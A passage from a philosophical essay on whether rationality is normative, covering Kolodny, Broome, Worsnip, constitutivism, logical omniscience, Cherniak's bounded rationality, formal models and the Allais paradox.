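Broome would reject step 2. He gives enkrasia wide scope, so the administrator can also satisfy it by giving up her belief that she ought to search the office. Kolodny replied that a requirement about how to respond to a conflict between two states of mind has wide scope only if a person can reason her way out of the conflict in either direction. If the administrator believes that she ought to search the office but doesn't intend to, she can reason from the belief to the intention. She can't reason from the missing intention to giving up the belief, because the absence of an intention has no content to reason from. Dropping the belief just because she doesn't intend to act on it would be closer to self-deception. She could drop it for lack of evidence, but then she would be responding to her evidence and not to the conflict.

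This test does not refute Broome, since his requirements concern the attitudes a person holds at a single time. They exclude a combination of attitudes without specifying how she should get out of it. Another of Kolodny's arguments therefore matters a good deal, and it applies whatever the scope of the requirements. If people always have a reason to be coherent, we should be able to say what it is. Coherence is often useful, because incoherent people tend to frustrate their own plans, but this is a reason to be coherent in general, not in every case. If weakness of will stops the administrator from searching the office, her lapse only benefits her. People may also need some coherence to have beliefs and intentions at all, but one lapse doesn't threaten that. Nor does coherence seem worth having for its own sake. In a 2007 paper, Kolodny thought it outlandish to rank "psychic tidiness" with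 ends such as friendship and knowledge.

He added that people rarely treat coherence as a reason. A walker who sees a dark sky and concludes that it will rain is thinking about the sky, not about how well the new belief would fit her other beliefs.

Kolodny still had to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake. On his "Transparency Account", someone who believes she ought to do something thinks there are reasons to do it. The pressure she feels comes from these apparent reasons, and rationality adds nothing to it. When an observer tells the administrator that she rationally ought to search the office, he is only pointing out how things look to her.

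Bridges, in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that this explanation fails. The explanation is most convincing for enkrasia, which is about a person's beliefs about what she ought to do. It is harder to extend to the woman who had a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. She may have no opinion about her reasons, so it is unclear which apparent reason she is ignoring. To account for the probability axioms, a follower of Kolodny would first have to derive them from requirements that do mention beliefs about reasons.

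### Broome's uncertainty

Broome used to disagree with the view that there is no reason to be rational, but according to Gjelsvik's *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?*, he later came close to endorsing it. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome thinks that rationality is probably normative but knows of no proof. He distinguishes two claims that someone might try to prove: that the fact that rationality requires something is itself a reason to do it, and the weaker claim that there is always some reason to do what rationality requires. He had concluded that the usefulness of rationality could not establish either claim.

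It isn't absurd to believe without proof that we have reasons to be rational. Most people believe that suffering is bad, though few could derive this from anything more basic. Gjelsvik argues that philosophers who take reasons to be primitive, meaning that they can't be defined in other terms, should accept that there are reasons to be rational. But a reason of this sort seems to be one among many, and others could outweigh it, so it isn't enough to make a formal theory the ultimate standard.

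### Rationality as responding to reasons

In books published in 2017 and 2018, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord hold that rationality is normative but deny that it consists in coherence. According to a review of Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* in *Mind*, he doubts, as Kolodny does, that there is a good answer to why people should always comply with coherence requirements. Some philosophers accept that these requirements are not normative but still count them as requirements of rationality. Kiesewetter finds it unclear what they mean by a rational requirement that nobody need have a reason to meet. He and Lord conclude that to be rational is to respond correctly to one's reasons. If so, nobody needs a further argument that there are reasons to be rational.

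Broome had rejected this view. A case from Bernard Williams shows the difficulty. A man who wants a gin and tonic has a glass of petrol that he believes is gin. The petrol is a reason not to drink, yet he is not irrational if he takes a sip. Unlike his reasons, which depend on what is in the glass, his rationality seems to depend only on his state of mind.

Kiesewetter and Lord answer that only the reasons available to a person count. For Lord, a person possesses a reason when she is in a position to know the relevant fact and also knows how to use it as a reason. The man is not in a position to know about the petrol, so he does not fail to respond to any reason he possesses. Both add that what a person ought to do also depends on her available reasons. Without this addition, a person could be rational and still not do what she ought to do.

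On this view, incoherence is a sign that a person's credences do not fit her evidence. If the woman's evidence supports a particular degree of confidence in rain, it cannot support both of her credences, so at least one of them does not fit. The axioms are enough to detect the problem, but finding out which credence is at fault requires looking at the evidence. The view also explains what was wrong with the walker who had always thought that dark skies mean fine weather. Her credences satisfied every axiom, but she had failed to respond to years of getting wet.

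Incoherence does not always show that someone has failed to respond to reasons, however. The author in the preface paradox has good evidence for each claim in her book, and good evidence that at least one of them is false. A theorist who identifies rationality with responding to reasons can say that she is rational and that consistency is not always required, which seems the right verdict. Intentions are harder for this theorist to explain. Suppose a student has equally good reasons to accept a place at either of two universities, and cannot attend both. She has sufficient reason to intend to go to each, but if she intends to go to both, something has gone wrong. One answer is that once she has settled on the first, she has a reason against intending to go to the second, because that intention would now be pointless or would disrupt her plans. This answer works if she has already made up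 her mind, but less well if she forms both intentions at once, since neither came first.

### Worsnip's two kinds of rationality

Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) defends coherence as a distinct kind of rationality, which he calls structural rationality. He contrasts it with substantive rationality, which is responding to reasons, and holds that neither kind reduces to the other.

His main argument is that following the evidence can conflict with being coherent, because a person's evidence can mislead her about what it supports. Suppose a nurse correctly calculates from a patient's chart that the right dose is 20 milligrams. A trustworthy colleague then tells her, wrongly, that she has accidentally taken a drug that makes people bad at arithmetic without their noticing. The chart still supports 20 milligrams, but she now has strong evidence that it does not. If she follows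 both the chart and her colleague's testimony, she will believe that the right dose is 20 milligrams and also that her evidence does not support this. These beliefs are incoherent, even though each fits the evidence about its subject.

Critics can reply that the colleague's warning also weakens the nurse's evidence for the dose itself, so her evidence supports becoming unsure of it and there is no conflict. This reply is right only if evidence about a person's reliability can cancel the support that a correct calculation gives. If it can't, someone who responds perfectly to her evidence may have to be incoherent, and Kiesewetter and Lord cannot treat every such incoherence as a sign of a mistake.

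Worsnip also offers a test for incoherence. Roughly, a set of attitudes is incoherent when it is part of the nature of those attitudes that anyone fully aware of holding them all is disposed to give up at least one. On this test, people can be incoherent when they are not fully aware of their attitudes. The test also identifies something that the various coherence requirements have in common.

He answers Kolodny's demand for a reason by saying that the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is a reason to treat it as off-limits when deliberating about what to think or do. It is not a reason for or against any attitude in the combination. On his view, the administrator who has read the enrolment records should therefore deliberate about which of her beliefs to revise, not whether to revise any. This avoids bootstrapping, because it gives her no reason for any particular belief. Kolodny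 could still ask why she should treat the combination as off-limits. A good answer is that her beliefs about fees can't all be true. But the preface writer's beliefs can't all be true either, and she seems entitled to keep them. So it looks as though either other considerations can defeat the reason, or it does not apply to every inconsistent set of beliefs.

### The constitutive argument

An older line of thought tries to make the search for a reason unnecessary. If certain norms are part of what it is to think or act, nobody who asks for a reason to follow them is in a position to refuse them. The argument runs:

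1. Certain norms are constitutive of thought and action, meaning that nothing counts as thinking or acting unless it is subject to them.
2. These norms have authority over anyone who thinks or acts.
3. Anyone who asks whether to accept the norms is already thinking, and anyone who sets about rejecting them is already acting.
4. So nobody who can raise the question is free of their authority.

Kant and Frege held a view of logic similar to the first premise. Frege wrote that the laws of logic prescribe how one should think "if one is to think at all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate an activity and rules that create it. Traffic laws regulate driving, and a driver who ignores them is still driving, whereas the rules of chess create the game.

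Since people can think illogically, the premise requires only that a thinker acknowledge the authority of logic in some way. William Taschek, interpreting Frege, suggests that this means she must be able to recognise logical mistakes, her own and other people's, when she is sincere and reflective, perhaps after some prompting. She does not have to be able to state the rules. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held related views, on which a creature has concepts only if others can interpret it as at least minimally sensitive to logical norms.

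Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman extended the strategy from thought to action. For Korsgaard, a person makes herself into a unified agent by acting, so that she acts as a whole rather than being moved by whichever impulse is strongest. Principles such as taking the means to one's ends unify her, so she must be guided by them to act at all. For Velleman, action aims at self-understanding, and agents try to do what makes sense to them given how they see themselves. Phil Clark describes how Velleman uses such an account to explain how practical reason can be objective, and then how it supports morality. Philosophers call this family of views constitutivism. Enoch (2011) writes in *Shmagency revisited* that constitutivism seems to be gaining ground, mostly because of Korsgaard and Velleman.

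Even if the argument is sound, its first premise covers much less than a formal theory of rationality. Intuitionists refuse to infer A from "not not-A", and they obviously think. So not every thinker must accept that inference, and the constitutive argument cannot settle the dispute between intuitionists and classical logicians. The encyclopedia suggests another way to choose between logics. Suppose two logics both preserve truth, and one licenses every inference the other does and more. Someone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer the stronger logic, because it can lead her to truths she could miss with the weaker one. But then we are judging logical norms by a further standard, the aim of having true beliefs.

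The gap is wider in decision theory. People who make the Allais choices violate the sure-thing principle, but they are plainly agents who deliberate and act. Christopher Cherniak argued that having beliefs and desires requires only minimal rationality, well short of the ideal. If he is right, the constitutive argument shows that agents must be coherent enough to count as agents, and most people easily meet that standard while violating several of Savage's axioms.

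David Enoch raised another objection to the argument in 2006. He imagined a "shmagent", a creature very similar to an agent but without the aim that constitutivists regard as essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it cannot act without aiming to constitute itself, it can reply that it doesn't care about acting and is happy to perform "shmactions", which resemble actions but lack that aim. If there is a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, that reason does not come from the nature of agency, so constitutivism has not explained all of normativity. If there is no such reason, Enoch says, it is hard to see why the norms of agency have any authority.

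Constitutivists reply that nobody can raise this question from outside agency. A chess player can stop playing and ask whether chess is worth playing, because asking this is not a move in chess. But only an agent can ask whether to be an agent. The shmagent who demands a reason is weighing considerations for and against, so it is already exercising the agency it claims it can decline.

Enoch does not think that being unable to leave a game gives anyone a reason to play it well. Suppose a man can never leave a chess game. He may still wonder whether he has any reason to try for checkmate, and telling him that he can't leave doesn't answer him. The constitutivist can reply that wondering this takes reasoning, which is not part of chess, and that nobody can step back from reasoning in the way the man steps back from chess. This is true, but it establishes only that the question has to come from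 an agent, not that it has an answer.

Other defenders don't rely on inescapability. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency can ground authoritative reasons for agents to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Similarly, a father has reasons to look after his children because he is their father, whether or not he had any reason to become one. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also thinks that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's constitutive norm comes from.

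The father's reasons are easy to accept because most people already believe that parents ought to look after their children. A constitutivist who wants the nature of agency to be the whole source of normativity cannot rely on such an independent belief. The reply from inescapability does support the more modest conclusion that no one who asks for a reason can coherently reject every norm of reasoning at once, because asking already allows that some considerations can count for or against others. But she can reject any one of the norms in a formal theory while relying on the rest.

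### Whether reasoning can make a person coherent

If people have reasons to be coherent, and ought to do only what they can do, then they must have some way of becoming coherent. The obvious way is by reasoning. Savage wanted to use his axioms "to police my own decision for consistency", which seems to assume that someone who notices a violation can correct it by reasoning. Broome complained that writers on rationality think their job is done once they have described its requirements. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden turned Broome's largely informal account of reasoning into a mathematical model to find out which requirements a person can meet by reasoning.

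The model represents a person's mind as a set $C$ of attitudes, such as the belief that it is raining or a preference for Rome over the mountains. A reasoning rule consists of a set $P$ of premise attitudes and a conclusion attitude $c$. If $C$ contains everything in $P$, applying the rule adds $c$ to $C$. The person applies her rules until they add nothing new. Her rules *achieve* a requirement if, whatever attitudes she starts with, she satisfies it at the end.

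| kind of requirement | condition | example | achievable by reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| closedness | if $C$ contains all of $P$, it contains $c$ | transitive preferences | yes |
| consistency | $C$ does not contain all of a forbidden set $F$ | not preferring each of two options to the other | no |
| completeness | $C$ contains at least one member of a set $U$ | preferring one of two options or being indifferent | not in general without risking inconsistency |

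Suppose Broome's Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to staying at home, but has not compared Rome with home. A rule for transitivity adds a preference for Rome over home, which makes his preferences transitive. Dietrich and colleagues prove that this works for any theory of rationality. One can write a rule for each of the theory's closedness requirements, and these rules never make consistent attitudes inconsistent. This is because attitudes are consistent, in their sense, if they are part of some fully rational set. That set satisfies the closedness requirements, so it already contains everything the rules could add.

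If staying at home is treated as a single option, Maurice's original preferences form a cycle, because he also prefers home to Rome. The same rule adds preferences for Rome over home, mountaineering over Rome, and home over mountaineering, so he now prefers each option to both of the others. If he keeps applying the rule, he will even prefer each option to itself, and his preferences will then be transitive but useless. No further rule can help. Rules only add attitudes, so a forbidden set that is present at the start is still present at the end, which proves the result about consistency.

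The result depends on Broome's thesis that the conclusion of reasoning cannot be the absence of an attitude. Someone who believes both A and not-A might reason to "I ought not to believe A", but that adds a belief without removing either of the original two.

Completeness fails for a different reason. Suppose Maurice has no preference between Rome and mountaineering but is not indifferent between them either. A rule with no premises, "prefer Rome to mountaineering", would fill the gap, but it would also apply if he already preferred mountaineering, leaving him with conflicting preferences. He needs a rule that applies only when he has no preference. That rule would have the absence of an attitude as a premise, and Broome denies that people can reason from absences. Kolodny relied on the same idea when he argued that nobody can reason from lacking an intention.

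Buridan's ass, which starves midway between two identical bales of hay, raises a similar problem for intentions. The ass is indifferent between the bales and prefers either to starving, so it ought to intend to go to one. Broome holds that it can reason to either intention and is free to choose which. Dietrich and colleagues point out that in their model nothing stops the ass from forming both intentions, and if it does, reasoning cannot remove either.

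These results may reflect Broome's definition of reasoning more than how people think. When the administrator reads the enrolment records, we would naturally say she reasons her way to giving up her belief about the effect of fees, but in the model she can only add a new belief that conflicts with the old one. Broome thinks automatic processes normally prevent people from having contradictory beliefs, and Dietrich and colleagues describe several ways reasoning could help these processes. It might remove a person's grounds for the old belief, produce a conflicting belief that keeps the old one from being renewed, or produce a conscious belief that displaces an unconscious one. So on this account people can become consistent, but the last step happens to them automatically, without their following a rule.

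People often choose one option when it is described as the status quo and another when it isn't, although nothing they care about has changed. Behavioural economists commonly attribute such reversals to errors in reasoning, and some use this to justify policies that "nudge" people towards better choices. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that the person may simply have no preference between the options. She has then made no mistake, because she had nothing to reason from, and automatic processes that are sensitive to the description determine her choice. They doubt that rationality requires her to have a preference here. A defender of completeness could answer that the requirement is an evaluation in Steinberger's sense, which a person can fall short of without being able to do anything about it. That would preserve the axiom as a description of ideal preferences, but Savage could no longer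 use it to police his decisions.

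## Ideal standards, models and limited thinkers

People fail to meet some rational requirements because they reason badly, but formal theories also include requirements that nobody could meet even by reasoning well. Harman objected that the simple principle linking logic and belief requires too much of people. The probability axioms require at least as much, because anyone who obeys them is certain of every logical truth, however long or obscure. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience, and usually take it to include believing every consequence of one's beliefs.

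### Why probability theory implies logical omniscience

If a proposition is the set of possibilities in which it is true, omniscience follows almost at once:

- A logical truth holds in every possibility, so it is the whole set $\Omega$, and $P(\Omega) = 1$.
- Two logically equivalent sentences hold in the same possibilities, so they must have the same credence.
- If $A$ implies $B$, every possibility in $A$ is also in $B$. So $B$ consists of $A$ plus a remainder $R$ that does not overlap with it, and $P(B) = P(A) + P(R) \ge P(A)$.

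Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the axioms of arithmetic imply it, but nobody has found a proof. A mathematician who is certain of the axioms gives the conjecture a credence of 0.95, because it has held in every case anyone has checked. This seems sensible, yet it breaks the third rule, and she can't find that out until someone finds a proof.

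Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, observes that philosophers disagree about how to interpret omniscience. Some regard it as an ideal, while others regard it as a false implication of the mathematics and ask when it does any harm.

Neither people nor computers can be logically omniscient. Church's result about first-order logic implies that a logically omniscient agent could do something no algorithm can, even with unlimited time and memory. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) says he was surprised to find no earlier discussion of this point.

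### Checking 138 beliefs

Consistency seems a more modest goal, at least for beliefs built from simple claims with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A truth table tests such beliefs mechanically by listing every combination of true and false for the simple claims. Suppose the university administrator believes that fees are high, that if fees are high only the rich will enrol, and that not only the rich will enrol. Her beliefs involve two simple claims, so the table has four lines. No line makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent. But each additional independent claim doubles the number of lines.

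Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. A proton is about $10^{-13}$ cm across and light travels $3 \times 10^{10}$ cm a second, so each line takes

$$\frac{10^{-13}}{3 \times 10^{10}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-24} \text{ seconds},$$

and the computer checks about $3 \times 10^{23}$ lines a second. (Cherniak's printed crossing time is nearly nine times too long, but his total uses roughly the right rate.) He took the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is about $6.3 \times 10^{17}$ seconds. In that time the computer could check about $1.9 \times 10^{41}$ lines.

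| independent claims | lines in the table | time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 49 days |
| 137 | $1.7 \times 10^{41}$ | 18 billion years |
| 138 | $3.5 \times 10^{41}$ | 37 billion years |
| 200 | $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ years |

So 138 beliefs are too many, and so are 137 if the universe is 13.8 billion years old, as currently estimated. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more beliefs. Cherniak roughly estimated that a human mind holds 2.3 million items, counting words, concepts, facts, memories and goals.

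Cherniak's number depends on truth tables, which are a clumsy method, but the underlying difficulty probably doesn't. Other methods can make some proofs much shorter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of proving that $n+1$ pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only $n$ holes. Resolution, a standard method, needs proofs that grow exponentially with $n$, while ordinary axiomatic systems have proofs that grow far more slowly. But testing consistency in general is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved this.

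### Minimal rationality

Some philosophers have held that a person has beliefs only if those beliefs are consistent. If so, the calculation would threaten the idea that people have beliefs. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argued that agency requires much less than consistency. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph his opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to save the photograph. Holmes can predict this because he knows roughly what his opponent believes and wants.

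Every day, people successfully use others' beliefs to predict what they will do. Holmes could not do this if having beliefs required no rationality, because a person's beliefs would then be no guide to her actions, or if it required perfect rationality, because no human being would then have beliefs. Cherniak concluded that an agent must make *some*, though not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that her beliefs and desires make useful, and must remove some of the inconsistencies that arise. She must also avoid doing too many things that make no sense given her beliefs, because even a creature that moved at random would occasionally do something suitable.

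Suppose a woman who wants to live seems to believe that she is below a dam, that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she never drew conclusions such as that the dam will break, however obvious and useful, we would have no reason to say she believed these things. But she could fail to draw one such conclusion and still believe them, particularly if she had never thought of the dam and the rain together.

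Daniel Dennett had asked how a standard below perfection could avoid being arbitrary. Cherniak answered that psychology determines much of the standard, by establishing which inferences people find easy and which beliefs they tend to recall together. He left open whether every agent must be able to make certain very simple inferences, such as modus ponens. *The Universality of Logic* argues against him that all rational creatures share some logical abilities. But a creature could have a few universal abilities and still be very far from omniscient.

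Minimal rationality is a condition for having beliefs, not a standard of good reasoning. Cherniak proposed a more demanding norm for good reasoning, which is that a person should make all and only the sound inferences that are feasible for her and seem useful to her. He also thought it would be irrational for a limited creature even to try to meet the ideal, since the woman below the dam has more urgent things to do than check her other beliefs for contradictions. That is a good objection to using the ideal as a procedure, but a defender can still claim that the ideal is the correct criterion.

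### Ideals that nobody can reach

*Why Ideal Epistemology?* makes that claim. Carr holds that the norms of ideal epistemology apply to actual people even though they fail to satisfy them. The obvious objection is that nobody ought to do what they can't do. Carr replies that what someone "can" do depends on which circumstances we hold fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both judgements are correct and rank the possibilities by the library's rules, but in the second we hold her distance from the library fixed, which excludes the best possibilities.

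Carr thinks ideal and non-ideal epistemology differ in the same way. If we hold the mathematician's limited brain fixed, she ought to remain slightly unsure of Goldbach's conjecture. But if we hold only her evidence fixed, and the axioms do imply the conjecture, she ought to be certain of it.

One might object that if a limited brain is no excuse for being unsure of the conjecture, perhaps limited evidence is no excuse either, and rationality requires knowing everything. Carr answers that a norm of believing every truth undermines itself. Suppose it is raining in Lima and a woman in London is uncertain whether it is. If she came to believe both of these truths, she would no longer be uncertain about the rain, so her belief that she is uncertain would be false.

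Carr prefers the ideal "ought" because the alternatives depend on arbitrary choices about which limits to hold fixed. We could hold fixed the limits of human memory, of this mathematician's memory, or of her memory when she is tired, and we would get a different standard each time. On this view, only the ideal standard doesn't depend on such choices or on convention.

But everyone fails to meet the ideal, so we can't use it alone to distinguish a careful scientist from a conspiracy theorist. We also need a ranking of imperfect states of mind, and Carr holds that ideal and non-ideal judgements are based on the same ranking. The probability axioms separate coherent states from incoherent ones but don't rank the incoherent ones. So even if the ideal is correct, the axioms are only part of Carr's standard.

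### Norms that fit the thinker

Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, starts from how we judge actions. Nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could manage it. We have no separate notion of rational action for people without bodies, and Thorstad is inclined to think that we likewise don't need one of rational thought for people without cognitive limits. He leaves open the milder view that bounded and ideal rationality are both legitimate ways of assessing people.

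Thorstad focuses more on how people inquire than on the beliefs they end up with. People often do best with heuristics, rules of thumb that ignore some of the evidence. A heuristic may save enough effort to justify some loss of accuracy. It can even be more accurate than an elaborate method, because elaborate methods tend to fit accidental patterns in the data. This advantage would remain even if thinking took no effort. Heuristics do badly in some environments, so Thorstad thinks we should ask where a heuristic works well, not whether it is rational in general.

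A good heuristic may occasionally produce incoherent credences. Suppose the woman whose credences in rain and no rain were both 0.6 got them by a quick method that is nearly always accurate, and could have avoided the error only by checking thousands of beliefs against one another. Thorstad would say that she inquired rationally, whether or not the credences themselves are rational.

Carr argued that standards for limited thinkers are conventional, because many different sets of rules could equally well play the coordinating role that Dogramaci describes. Thorstad grants this about Dogramaci's view but denies that bounded rationality depends on that view. What is rational for a person depends on her own abilities, so someone who can easily think for longer may be obliged to. People also find it hard to tell which heuristics they are using, so a community would have difficulty enforcing rules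 about them. A theorist could instead judge ways of thinking by their accuracy, by their consequences, or by how coherent they leave the thinker. This avoids conventionalism, but each option needs a standard for comparing heuristics, and none gets that standard from a list of heuristics.

Expected utility theory might supply a standard for limited thinkers by treating thinking as one more act whose benefits can be weighed against the effort it takes. Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, examines this idea for artificial agents. He borrows a case from Ian Hacking, in which a gambler bets on which of two products of binary numbers is larger, for example 11001 × 10011 or 10110 × 10101 (475 and 462 in decimal). She can guess or do the multiplications. To decide whether multiplying is worth the effort, she has to compare that effort with the risk of guessing wrong, and the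 comparison also takes effort. She could ask whether the comparison is worth making, but that question seems no easier to answer.

To escape the regress, the agent has to use a simplified model of its own reasoning without having calculated that it is the best one. Tash concludes that a limited agent cannot apply formal rationality to itself. A designer can judge from outside whether the agent uses its time well, but the designer also relies on unexamined assumptions, which only someone else can judge.

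So no limited agent can justify all of its thinking by calculation. Expected utility could still be the right criterion, since there could be a fact about which program would have done best even if nobody ever worked it out. But anyone who judges which program that is has to choose the programs to compare and the probabilities to use.

### Getting closer to the ideal

People who accept an unreachable ideal often say they should get as close to it as they can. Carr warns that getting closer may not always be an improvement. A small example shows one way this can happen.

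Suppose a woman has credences in drizzle, downpour, rain (drizzle or downpour) and dry weather. Her credences in drizzle and downpour should add up to her credence in rain, and her credences in rain and dry weather should add up to 1. At first she breaks both rules. She then notices the first mistake and corrects it by raising her credence in rain to 0.7.

| | drizzle | downpour | rain | dry | rules broken | sure loss on rain and dry tickets |
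|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 2 | 20 cents |
| after one correction | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1 | 30 cents |
| halfway to the nearest coherent credences | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 2 | 10 cents |

She now breaks one rule instead of two. But if a bookmaker sells her a one-dollar ticket on rain and another on dry weather, she now pays $1.30 for a certain dollar instead of $1.20. The correction does not help her against a bookmaker who also sells tickets on drizzle and downpour, because he could take 30 cents from her before or after it.

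Julia Staffel, who has worked on degrees of incoherence with Glauber De Bona, replies to cases like this that whether becoming less incoherent is an improvement depends on how we measure closeness. She holds that, on suitable measures, moving directly towards the nearest coherent credences is always beneficial. Counting broken rules is a poor measure. If we treat the four credences as coordinates and use straight-line distance, the woman starts 0.19 from the nearest coherent credences, which are 0.32, 0.22, 0.54 and 0.46. Her correction takes her further away, to 0.23.

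In the last row of the table, she has instead moved halfway towards the nearest coherent credences. She still breaks both rules, but by less, and she is more accurate whatever the weather. We can measure inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding up the results. If it drizzles, her score falls from 0.970 to 0.943, and it falls by the same 0.027 if there is a downpour or if it stays dry.

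Even a change that makes a thinker fully coherent can make her less accurate, depending on its direction. The woman with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain could lower her credence in rain to 0.4. She would then satisfy every axiom, but if it rained, her inaccuracy would rise from 0.52 to 0.72. Moving both credences to 0.5 would instead lower it to 0.50.

So approaching the ideal can be a reliable improvement, but only in certain directions and on certain measures. The probability axioms don't determine which measure to use, and Staffel's defence relies on benefits such as accuracy. A limited thinker may also be unable to find the right direction. Someone with a credence of 1 in each of 138 claims has coherent credences only if the claims are consistent. Checking this could be as hard as Cherniak's problem.

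### Formal theories as models

Roussos avoids the question of how close people are to the ideal by denying that the formal theory was meant as a true description of rational people. He thinks philosophers who work with credence functions are best understood as building models, as scientists do. Before him, Michael Titelbaum described his 2012 book as a framework for building models in formal epistemology, and in 2013 Mark Colyvan wrote about the idealisations in normative models.

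Roussos's example of a scientific model is a pond. If $N_t$ is the number of fish in week $t$, as a fraction of what the pond can hold, then

$$N_{t+1} = 4N_t(1 - N_t).$$

One equation for fish populations predicts that a pond that is 20% full will be 64% full a week later and 92% full the week after that. The equation leaves out fishing, treats all fish as alike and counts time only in weeks, but it captures how crowding limits growth. It also implies, implausibly, that a half-full pond will be completely full a week later and empty the week after. Someone who understands the model knows which of its results to take seriously, and Roussos compares this knowledge to the key of a map.

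He suggests that credences work similarly. Giving every claim a precise number is a deliberate distortion, like assuming a frictionless plane in physics. Decision theory also leaves out every attitude except belief and desire, much as the equation leaves out fishing. How much such simplifications matter depends on what the model is used for. Logical omniscience, for example, matters little when a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella, because anyone can see what her few possibilities imply. But the model is no help to a mathematician who wants to know whether a proof of Goldbach's conjecture is worth a year's work, since it already gives probability 1 to everything that follows from axioms she is sure of.

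Roussos argues that philosophers have little choice but to treat Bayesian epistemology as a model. If it is a theory that aims at literal truth, it contains many falsehoods and no clear method for separating them from the claims that matter. Modellers have such methods. But a model has a limited range, and its normative conclusions may depend on its false assumptions. Scientists accept these limits, and model water as a continuous fluid to study waves but as a collection of particles to study how ink spreads.

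Cherniak rejected economists' comparison of ideal rationality with the ideal gas laws, which treat molecules as perfectly elastic points and still predict fairly well. He thought the ideal was often more like phlogiston theory, the discarded account of burning, because people have no special tendency to choose the best act when finding it is as hard as proving Goldbach's conjecture. This objection is serious if we use the theory of ideal rationality to predict behaviour. It matters less if we use the theory to assess or guide people, but then we need to explain why a false description of someone should affect what she does.

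Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, use Colyvan's distinction between two kinds of idealisation. A normative idealisation describes people as they ought to be, whereas a descriptive idealisation is a falsehood that makes the mathematics easier. Among the axioms of expected utility, they are confident only that transitivity is normative. They regard continuity as plainly descriptive because it requires implausibly fine-grained preferences. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good to her as B. They say much the same about completeness in most applications, since some options may really not be comparable.

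Beck and Jahn describe an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues (2001), who asked people to choose between treatments that would certainly extend their lives by some years and riskier ones that might give them more years or kill them at once. The researchers used each person's answers to fit a psychological model of how she chooses, and from that model derived an expected utility model meant to show how she *should* have ranked the treatments. If the second model ranks two treatments that she found impossible to compare, she can reasonably ask why she should accept its ranking.

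Beck and Jahn consider two accounts of the authority of normative models. On the first, a model is like an argument, and its conclusions get their normative force from its assumptions. This account works well for transitivity, but when a recommendation also depends on continuity or completeness, one of the premises is false or has no normative support.

On the other account, which they tentatively prefer, we use a model to extend judgements we already have good reason to trust. The model captures a pattern in the cases where we are sure what to do, and we apply that pattern to cases where we aren't. False assumptions do no harm if they help to capture the pattern. However, the guidance is fairly weak, and several patterns may fit the same judgements. Suppose the walker is sure only that she should take her umbrella when the chance of rain is 60% or more. With her original utilities, maximising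 expected utility and choosing the act with the best worst outcome both support this judgement. But at a 40% chance of rain, she should leave the umbrella at home under the first rule and take it under the second, and her firm judgements can't settle which rule to follow.

On either account, something outside the model gives it authority. If its force comes from its assumptions, we need reasons to accept them, and if it extends judgements we already trust, those judgements need some other justification. The same is true on Roussos's view, where a model succeeds by being adequate for a purpose that it does not itself determine. A formal theory that is *only* a model therefore can't be an ultimate standard.

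A defender can answer that the mathematics is a model of perfect rationality, and that perfect rationality is ultimate. This comes close to Carr's view that the norms of ideal epistemology are genuine norms, not approximations to them. The answer suits logical omniscience, which we arrive at by imagining a thinker with no limits on memory or calculation, but it suits completeness badly. Broome's Maurice could have unlimited computing power and still have no preference between Rome and the mountains, so anyone who thinks he ought to have one needs a different argument.

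## How a formal standard is chosen and justified

Savage hoped that people would accept his axioms on reflection, but many thoughtful people make choices that violate one of them, the sure-thing principle. They have to give up either the choices or the principle. Pointing out that the choices violate the principle doesn't help them decide, since that is the conflict they are trying to resolve.

### The Allais choices

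The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known conflict of this kind in 1953. In a common version, someone is about to draw one of 100 numbered tickets. A woman may choose gamble A or gamble B, and in a separate problem she may choose C or D. The gambles pay these prizes, in millions of dollars:

| | ticket 1 | tickets 2–11 | tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
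| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich and B might leave them with nothing. They also prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of winning seems hardly worse than an 11% chance, and the prize is five times as big. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky tried a similar pair of problems with much smaller prizes. In the first, 82% of participants took the certain prize, and in the second, 83% took the larger but less likely prize.

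No utilities fit both preferences. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of winning nothing, 1 million and 5 million. If the woman maximises expected utility and prefers A to B, then

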